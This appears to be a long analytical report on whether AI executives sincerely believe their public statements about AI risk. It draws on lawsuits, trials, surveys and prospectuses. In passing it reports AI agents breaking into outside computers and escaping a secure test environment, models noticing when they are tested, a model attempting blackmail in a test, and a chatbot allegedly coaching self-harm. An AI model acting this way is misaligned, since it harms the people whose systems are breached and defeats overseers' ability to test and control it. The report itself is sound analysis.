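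Turley's message is stronger evidence because he ran the product and was writing about the same question that OpenAI answers in public. OpenAI's best defence is that "substitute" has a narrower meaning in copyright law. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that nobody owns facts. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long a new phone's battery lasts may no longer need a newspaper's review, but on this argument OpenAI has taken nothing that the newspaper owns. Turley could have meant that readers would stop visiting publishers' sites, while the public statement may have meant only that ChatGPT does not replace the articles' protected wording.

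Like the tobacco companies' defence about "addiction", this works only if the writer really meant the narrow sense. OpenAI's sentence appears in a passage explaining copyright law, which supports the view that the writer did. But an ordinary reader could easily take it as an assurance that ChatGPT doesn't take readers away from publishers, and the head of ChatGPT evidently expected that ChatGPT would.

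The two sides dispute the effect on publishers. According to the brief, Microsoft's data showed that people clicked on links to news sites far less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* puts the drop at 83–93% for the Times and the Daily News. OpenAI responds that Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, found that using ChatGPT did not affect how often people visited the publishers' sites. Both findings could be true, for example if many chatbot users would not have visited a news site anyway.

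The two sides also count copying differently. OpenAI reports that its expert found only 24 cases of word-for-word copying in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Mother Jones reports that an OpenAI expert found more than 400,000 matching 25-word sequences between ChatGPT's responses and Mother Jones articles alone. The magazine acknowledges that some of these may be quotations that both took from the same source.

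The publishers also allege that after they sued, OpenAI built a filter to block the output of only their articles. If so, conversations recorded after the filter was added would understate how readily the models repeat those articles. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of ChatGPT's output from before it installed a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

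The messages also do not establish how much each executive knew. Brockman knew that someone had found a way around a paywall. Nadella testified that paywalled material should be licensed, and that if he had known OpenAI was training on it, he would have used Microsoft's right to make OpenAI retrain its models. The publishers allege that Microsoft built a web crawler to collect training text for OpenAI, and that the resulting dataset included at least 160,903 of their works, but this does not show that Nadella knew any of those works came from behind a paywall.

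Some of OpenAI's messages may never become public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) describes a dispute over what the company told its lawyers about deleting pirated data. Judge Sidney Stein said the messages might be legally protected, but it was "not a good look" for OpenAI to have changed its position. The messages could be very costly for OpenAI if they showed that it knowingly broke the law.

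Both sides have also been selective in public. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive court filings without mentioning any that supported the publishers. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation's proposed brief, in which the foundation accepted that training was probably fair use but argued that reproducing web pages in answers probably was not. OpenAI says that the publishers' lawyers failed to disclose that they had funded one of the main studies they cited. According to OpenAI, the court granted its motion about the study in October and the publishers withdrew the study.

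By late November 2026, OpenAI's log of the case listed no ruling on fair use. Even if the companies lose, the ruling may not settle whether anyone was dishonest, because a company can sincerely but wrongly believe that its copying is lawful. But the messages show that senior people privately expected their products to take readers away from publishers, while OpenAI publicly denied harming the publishers' market.

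### The Tumbler Ridge complaints

The most serious allegation about harm to users concerns a mass shooting in Canada. The authorities say that in February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher, then herself. Eight months earlier, according to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and Altman later apologised for not alerting them. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting.

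The dispute is over who decided not to tell the police, and why. In thirty complaints covered by NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. Chris Lehane leads that team, which handles public relations and politics. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone who reported to him made the decision, and that Altman approved it.

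The complaint makes that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. Kwon should know who made the decision, but he also has a stake in how people judge it because the investigators work for him. In the remarks NPR quotes, he does not address whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

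In April, when families of seven other victims sued, OpenAI said in a statement that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If the investigators had recommended a referral, that statement would look like a misleading description of what happened in 2025. It could still be true if a manager thought the threat was credible but not imminent, or if OpenAI was describing a newer policy. We could answer most of these questions with the investigators' written recommendation, if there was one, and a record of who rejected it. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them.

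Other lawsuits are closer to the tobacco cases because they challenge what OpenAI told the public. In June 2026 Florida accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning of its dangers. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Whether OpenAI lied would again depend on what the people who approved the marketing knew.

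### What *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He later sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission by turning it into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

In 2015 emails released through the lawsuit, Altman discussed the idea for the company with Musk. He thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. That February he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", so he was telling the public about the danger at least as plainly as he was telling Musk.

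The most disputed exhibit was Brockman's private journal. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that he wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and, in another entry, called his public commitment to the nonprofit mission "a lie". In January Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she refused to end the case before trial, saying its entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding whether the case should go ahead, not whether he had deceived anyone. OpenAI's lawyers objected that Musk's side had picked the entries from hundreds of pages of private reflection and that they were "staged for maximum misrepresentation".

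A journal can be better evidence of belief than a memo, because the writer usually isn't trying to persuade a colleague or protect himself in court. But people also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject. The entry about money proves little, since Brockman could have both wanted a billion dollars and believed in the mission. The word "lie" is more damaging, but "our promise was a lie" is only a confession if it stands alone. If he wrote "if we convert in a few months, our promise was a lie", he could have been warning himself not to break it. Brockman testified that the mission had always been his main goal. Even on the worst reading, he misled people about OpenAI's commitment to being a nonprofit, not about how dangerous AI was.

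The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the board that briefly removed Altman in 2023, testified that there had been concerns about his truthfulness. Toner had already claimed in a 2024 podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the firing, replied that an outside review had found that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety. Both accounts could be accurate, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive without believing that the company's products are unsafe. If Toner is right, Altman was not candid with his board about OpenAI's safety measures, even though he was candid with the public about the danger of AI in general.

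On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether Brockman and Altman had deceived him, so the verdict is not evidence either way. Musk said he would appeal.

News reports of the trial by The Next Web, The Philadelphia Inquirer and ABC News quote no document in which an OpenAI leader privately feared a catastrophe while assuring the public that there was little risk. That is only weak evidence that no such document exists, because the case was about a charity's promises. The judge told lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers did call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, who warned that companies were in a dangerous winner-take-all race. They paid him $5,000 an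 hour, but he had already been warning about advanced AI for years.

Musk testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI, but the judge observed that he was building a company "in the exact same space". His concerns could still be sincere. He may believe, as Altman seems to have believed in 2015, that the technology is coming anyway and that he would handle it better than his rivals. That belief is convenient for anyone who wants to build a profitable AI company, so it could easily be motivated by self-interest.

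### Exit agreements and lobbying papers

Some of the people best placed to describe OpenAI's private views had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it or disclose that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. That equity could be worth a great deal, so giving it up to speak freely would be evidence of sincerity.

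Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, which he had signed, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. He could therefore have known about the provision, but he may not have read the relevant pages, because chief executives sign many long documents prepared by their lawyers. Either he misrepresented what he knew, or he signed away his colleagues' rights without checking. OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

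The agreements are poor evidence that managers privately thought AI was dangerous, since a company might want to silence complaints about pay or office politics just as much as warnings about safety. But the agreements make the absence of public complaints before 2024 less reassuring, because someone who saw a problem might have stayed silent to protect their equity.

OpenAI's private lobbying in Europe was more reassuring about AI's risks than its public statements, the reverse of the tobacco companies' pattern. In 2023 *Time* magazine obtained papers that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. In them, the company argued that GPT-3, one of its early language models, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a legal category that carries stricter duties. By May 2023 Altman was telling American senators that AI could go badly wrong and that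 the government should license the most powerful models.

The two positions are compatible, though. Whether the draft law counted a system as "high-risk" depended largely on how people used it, and someone could honestly think GPT-3 fairly harmless while fearing its successors. OpenAI also said that European policymakers had asked for its comments. The papers therefore show that a company can warn about future systems without losing much, while opposing stricter rules for the product it is selling now, but they don't show that Altman's warnings were insincere.

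### A lawsuit built on public warnings

In November 2026 four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on public statements by the companies and their leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 blog post, Musk's remark that developing AI is like "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

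The plaintiffs chose their quotations too. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as estimating about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that he also gave a 75% chance that things go well. The plaintiffs also quote Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime, which sounds more like a dark joke than a forecast.

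The complaint also lists incidents in which AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own, allegedly broke into other organisations' computers, including an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not discover the July attack until days later. A delay in telling the victim of a breach is evidence of concealment only if the company already knew about the breach, while the time before it knew is evidence of poor monitoring.

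The plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone lied. They argue that the companies violate California's unfair competition law through business practices that endanger public health and interfere with other people's property. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters.

In the tobacco cases, lawyers needed secret memos to show that executives knew of the danger. AI executives have already acknowledged serious dangers in public, so it would be hard for their companies to claim they never recognised a risk. A company might instead have to argue that its chief executive was exaggerating, or was talking about distant systems rather than the ones it is building. The suit could also give executives a reason to stop warning about risks, since the plaintiffs are using those warnings to seek a ban on their products. If the case reaches discovery, the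 plaintiffs could ask for the companies' internal estimates of catastrophic risk and compare them with the public ones.

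## Do AI researchers believe what they say about risk?

Outsiders don't have the AI companies' internal estimates of catastrophic risk, so they have to judge what insiders believe from what they say, what they do and what they have given up. There are four main possibilities. Hidden alarm means insiders are frightened in private but reassure the public, as some tobacco executives did. Motivated optimism means they sincerely think the risk is low, partly because they would lose a lot by thinking otherwise. Alarm with a convenient conclusion means they sincerely fear AI but have decided it is better to build it themselves than to leave it to somebody worse. Exaggerated alarm means they overstate the danger to make their product sound powerful or to win regulation that keeps smaller rivals out.

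| Hypothesis | What they say in private | Experts without a stake | Their view before they had a stake | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden alarm | More worried than in public | More worried than the companies admit | Could be anything | Hide warnings and silence people who leave |
| Motivated optimism | As calm as in public | More worried | Perhaps more worried | Build quickly and spend little on safety |
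| Alarm with a convenient conclusion | As worried as in public | As worried, but less sure that these companies should build it | Already worried | Keep building while asking everyone to slow down |
| Exaggerated alarm | Calmer than in public | Less worried | Not worried until worry paid | Drop the warnings when they cost money |

### What insiders say among themselves

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

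Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning an AI much smarter than people. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected this and similar posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not estimate the chance of extinction but thought humanity would need a lot of luck.

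If Coxon is right, AI researchers are more worried in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if they were exaggerating the risk. But he named nobody and quoted no private conversation, and Hubinger gave no example of a misleadingly calm public statement. The people who posted in agreement may also be unrepresentative, since colleagues who thought the fear was overblown had less reason to post.

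The gap also seems much smaller than the one in the tobacco industry, where executives denied a danger that their scientists had described to them. Dario Amodei's public estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is about as alarming as what Hubinger wrote. Coxon's complaint is mostly about tone, but tone can still mislead people. A listener who hears "very real risks" in a cheerful speech will probably not imagine a one-in-four chance of disaster.

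Coxon also distinguished between his two employers. He said many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the danger, whereas people at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries the thread in Turkish). Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports a similar description of the labs' leaders from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He says they see themselves as the good side and think that stopping would make matters worse. Both descriptions come from critics, but they very closely match a pattern in which people are alarmed about the risk and still conclude that they should keep building, which suits their interests.

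### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at that price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 pages, or about 14% of the 277 reported in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus had about 80 pages on risks, out of 261, and only 48 on the business.

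The page counts are weak evidence of what anyone believes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. SpaceX's shorter list could reflect its managers' views about AI or just its lawyers' style.

The content of the warnings is more useful. In the draft, Anthropic conceded that its models may notice when they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Tobacco companies volunteered nothing like that to investors or smokers. The prospectus is therefore evidence that Anthropic is not hiding alarm, at least about the general danger.

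Hubinger was blunter than the filing. He wrote that Anthropic does not have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. In the passages quoted in news reports, the filing mostly describes what could happen, such as AI advancing "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The two statements are compatible because superintelligence does not exist yet, but an investor would learn more about the company's current position from Hubinger's post.

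### Did the worry come before the money?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, when Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligence. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he said he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing organisations could cooperate on it. Sam Altman also published a blog post about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity before he co-founded OpenAI.

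This is strong evidence that their companies did not create their fear, though the two men could still be exaggerating it now. It also covers only part of their position, because the interview passages Alexander quotes are about the danger and the need for cooperation, and contain no claim that founding another competitor would help. Amodei founded one in 2021, so his current view of how to respond to the danger, unlike his fear, may well have developed alongside his financial stake.

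### What researchers outside the companies think

If the companies were inventing or inflating the danger, researchers with nothing to sell should be much less worried. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives these results for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

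| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average estimate | 18% |
| Median estimate | 10%, up from 5% in 2023 |
| Researchers who put it at 10% or more | 51% |
| Researchers who put it at 25% or more | 26% |

Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the survey team removed people it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been keener to answer. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants, and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. In that round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

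The wording matters even more when researchers can name their own concerns. Portfolio also describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, but the two surveys give very different impressions of how much researchers think about extinction. The AI Impacts respondents were also divided on how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

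These surveys are less useful for comparing industry with academia. According to Portfolio, staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. A survey that reaches few of these employees can't establish Alexander's claim that they are no more alarmed than outsiders, but it does show that the fear is common among researchers who work elsewhere.

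A direct test of motivated belief would compare researchers' confidential risk estimates with the value of their shares, preferably using estimates made both before and after they received the shares. The public estimates of well-known people are a poor substitute but still informative. Most of the estimates below come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which took them from other compilations. Kokotajlo's comes from Alexander.

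| Person | Position | Stated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Runs a $3 billion AI company | Below 0.01% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic who now campaigns on AI risk | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Runs an AI company | 10–30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Runs a nonprofit that warns about AI | About 80% |
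| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founded an institute that warns about AI | Above 95% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some people mean extinction and others mean any permanent disaster. Still, Amodei and Musk give about the same odds as Hinton and Bengio, which does not fit well with either the idea that owning an AI company makes people understate the danger or the idea that it makes them exaggerate it. The two highest estimates come from people whose organisations exist to warn about AI. That work may have made them more alarmed, or they may have chosen it because they were already alarmed.

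### What people gave up

Resigning can be a costly signal of what someone believes, an act too expensive for a person who did not believe it. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he thought this could cost him about $2 million in equity. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

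That is true of Anthropic, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if alarm raised the value of AI companies. Alarm seems more likely to lower their value, in which case he has spoken against his own interest twice.

However, people who denounce AI companies can make a good living. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, though he doesn't think these invalidate the warnings. Speaking out for personal gain would also have been a strange gamble for Coxon, who gave up shares in a company about to go public and could not have known how many people would read his posts. Kokotajlo's choice is even harder to explain by ambition, because he made it before such warnings attracted this much attention.

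Both men's departures are good evidence that they believe what they say, but do not show that AI will kill anyone or that the companies are hiding something. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that it would have to cut corners later. Since he had also accused the company of acting irresponsibly, he presumably considers the race itself irresponsible.

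It is much easier to say one would make a sacrifice than to make it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company listed. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But keeping or selling the shares would not reveal much about Thomas's sincerity, because destroying them would not make anyone safer and he could do more good by selling them and giving the money to safety research.

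Researchers who stay at AI labs can be sincere as well. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that largely agrees with Coxon, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

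### What the companies did

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and six days after that it released another model. Hindustan Times also reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

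Six percent looks very low for a company whose head of alignment science thinks the field might fail to prevent human extinction. There are some innocent explanations. The figure covers a single week, and some safety research needs people and ideas more than computing power. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, it may not yet know how to use ten times as much computing power on the problem. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with any claim that safety comes first.

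The releases do not strictly contradict the essay, because Amodei asked everyone to slow down together. Anthropic's draft prospectus explains why it would not want to slow down alone. New models increase customers' use and therefore revenue, and frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". This is what we would expect from people who are alarmed about risk but reach a conclusion that is convenient for them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, objects that the companies could stop unilaterally and that they exaggerate how much they depend on one another.

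After one of its agents escaped a secure test environment in September, OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most capable models, and it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman, citing safety, also said the company would not go public in 2026. OpenAI made these expensive decisions voluntarily, and a company only pretending to be afraid would probably have avoided them. But by then OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since its agents had broken into outside computers and it faced lawsuits.

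The reasoning behind "better that we build it" is not absurd. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if his rivals lead, but only 10% if his own company does. With a 30% chance of taking the lead, he would reduce the overall risk by competing:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that adds four percentage points to the risk no matter who leads, the total is 21%, and he should have stayed out. With these invented numbers, the decision depends on whether the extra hurry adds more or less than three points, which nobody can measure. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore find a respectable argument for either answer, but he has a financial interest in the one that lets him keep his company.

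### Is the alarm marketing?

Some critics of AI companies' warnings accuse the companies of sincere motivated belief rather than lying. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public and benefits from the image of geniuses whose creations are too powerful for anyone else to understand. He adds that the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. Sincere belief would make private fear match public fear, so Coxon's testimony does not refute Ball's charge.

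Ed Zitron's *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (2026) is harsher. Zitron complains that Coxon offered few specific concerns, and quotes a *Fortune* journalist who pointed out that Coxon had not published emails or named an executive who ignored a warning. He also objects that Coxon ignored people whom chatbots have allegedly harmed, and concludes that Coxon does not care about actual harms. The lack of specifics is a fair reason not to treat Coxon as a witness to wrongdoing, but it is little evidence that he is insincere, because someone can fear a technology without having caught his employer breaking a rule.

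Others see a more ordinary commercial motive. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the share sales, and that the largest labs could use their reputation for safety to keep smaller rivals out. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, said the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards rather than asking for more oversight from that centre.

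Alexander replies that all the conspiracy stories are clearly false, because independent experts are just as worried and the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear is invented, but not to Stosz, whose point is about the remedies the companies propose. Someone who sincerely fears AI may still prefer regulation that suits his business. Alexander also describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, which became true only when he quit Google in 2023.

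Kantrowitz argues that the warnings are bad marketing, because they encourage politicians to delay data centres and pause development when the companies need to grow. Stock prices support his argument. On 14 and 15 September, after Amodei's essay, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in market value as traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Anthropic was preparing to sell its own shares at the time, which makes it less likely that Amodei wrote the essay to raise their price.

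Shares then recovered, partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that slowing the pace would not mean investing less. The two are compatible, since the companies could spend the money on safety or on serving existing customers. But investors heard that the spending would continue, while the public heard that the danger was urgent enough to slow the industry down. Moran reports that at the listing in November, Amodei again mentioned "very real risks" but mostly spoke of a rare opportunity to shape AI for the better.

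The companies seem to use safety in their marketing, and Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising it. That alone does not make the fear insincere, since a carmaker can advertise airbags and also sincerely believe in them.

### The people who are not worried

Many people who play down the risk have just as much money at stake. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, called the labs' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. He also said that if the labs could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* notes that he argued against more regulation of the industry.

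Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) puts Huang's stake in Nvidia at about 3.61% of a $4 trillion company, or roughly $144 billion. Anthropic's seven founders together hold almost exactly as much, yet they and Huang say opposite things about the danger of AI. They benefit financially from different beliefs. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so it loses if anyone slows down. Anthropic can gain customers by seeming more careful than its rivals, and it would keep its lead if they all had to slow down together.

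Huang's optimism therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's alarm. His remarks are consistent with motivated optimism, but also with having thought carefully about the question and not being worried. The public record described here contains no private memo in which he expresses fear, and no evidence of what he thought before Nvidia's chips became essential to AI. He also took no personal risk by dismissing the danger, since a catastrophe would harm him whatever he had said about it.

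LeCun is a slightly better case for independent judgement. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, so he is as well qualified as they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* listed his estimate of less than 0.01% in August 2025, before he left Meta to start his own company, so his view did not come from his stake in that company. But Meta, which was also building AI, was paying him when he gave the estimate. If he is right, about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey overestimate the risk by a factor of at least a thousand. Such a low estimate needs strong arguments, and his qualifications are not enough, because Hinton and Bengio share them.

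### Which explanation fits whom

The safety researchers who have spoken out are almost certainly sincere. They have less to gain than executives do, several have criticised their own employers, and they say the same things in private as in public. But people who fear AI are more likely to choose safety work, so we can't assume that their colleagues in engineering and sales share their views. Much less is known about what those colleagues believe. If Coxon is right about OpenAI, many of them have not thought very hard about the risk, and are neither lying nor especially optimistic.

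The best explanation for what Anthropic's leaders say about risk is that they are sincerely alarmed but have drawn a conclusion that suits their interests. The same is probably true of Altman, though this is less certain because former board members have questioned his truthfulness on other subjects. Hidden alarm explains little of what Anthropic's leaders or Altman say about catastrophe, but it could explain narrower claims, such as how well a particular model performed in a test or how ChatGPT affects publishers. If Huang is biased, his interests have most likely made him too optimistic, but the evidence is too thin to show that he is biased at all.

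How far to trust these people also depends on what they are claiming:

| Claim | Is the speaker probably sincere? | How much could a stake have distorted it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI could be catastrophic" | Yes | Not much, since many researchers without a stake agree |
| "The chance is 10%" | Yes, as a guess | A lot, because nobody can calculate the true figure |
| "Our model tried to blackmail someone in a test" | Yes, and outsiders can try to repeat the test | Little, if they succeed |
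| "It is better that we build it" | Usually | More than any other claim here |
| "Regulators should adopt our standards" | Perhaps | A lot, because the speaker's company would benefit |

Amodei made a similar distinction in 2025, when critics accused Anthropic of "safety theater". He told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people can verify some of the company's claims now, while others depend on the future and will sometimes turn out wrong. The claim that Anthropic makes the world safer by competing is harder to check than either kind, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

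## Which safeguards work against lies, and which against sincere bias?

A fine for lying about risk can deter the engineer who privately thinks the product is dangerous, but not the founder who believes it is safe. Document retention, discovery and whistleblower protection help outsiders find out what people at the company knew, so they too are useful only if somebody there knew of the danger. If everyone who saw the test results has found reasons to discount them, the files will be full of sincere reassurances and nobody will contact a regulator. An independent judge can examine the evidence herself, whatever people at the company believe.

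| Safeguard | Against a liar | Against a sincere believer | Against someone avoiding the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements | Useful if someone can prove what he knew | Little use | Useful if the law treats avoidance as knowledge |
| Document retention and discovery | Useful if he or his colleagues wrote things down | Useful only if colleagues disagreed in writing | May reveal a cancelled test |
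| Whistleblower protection | Useful if a colleague knows the truth | Useful if a colleague disagrees | Useful if a colleague saw him refuse to look |
| Compulsory tests | Useful if outsiders see the results | Some use, but he may explain the results away | Very useful |
| Thresholds set before the test | Useful if he can't hide the results | Very useful if he can't change them | Useful if the test is compulsory |
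| An assessor he can't choose or dismiss | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful if she can order tests |

Whistleblowing can help against a sincere believer if someone else at the company disagrees with him. David Lochridge, for example, could report Titan's defects without claiming that Stockton Rush was lying. But a report like his is useful only if somebody investigates it.

### Making people argue against themselves

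Telling people that they are biased does not seem to help. In earlier work with the motorcycle lawsuit, reviewed by Babcock and Loewenstein, researchers warned participants about self-serving bias, but this reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

Babcock and colleagues then tried a more demanding exercise with 49 pairs of business students. After reading the case, the students in about half of the pairs had to write down the weaknesses in their own side's position.

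| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

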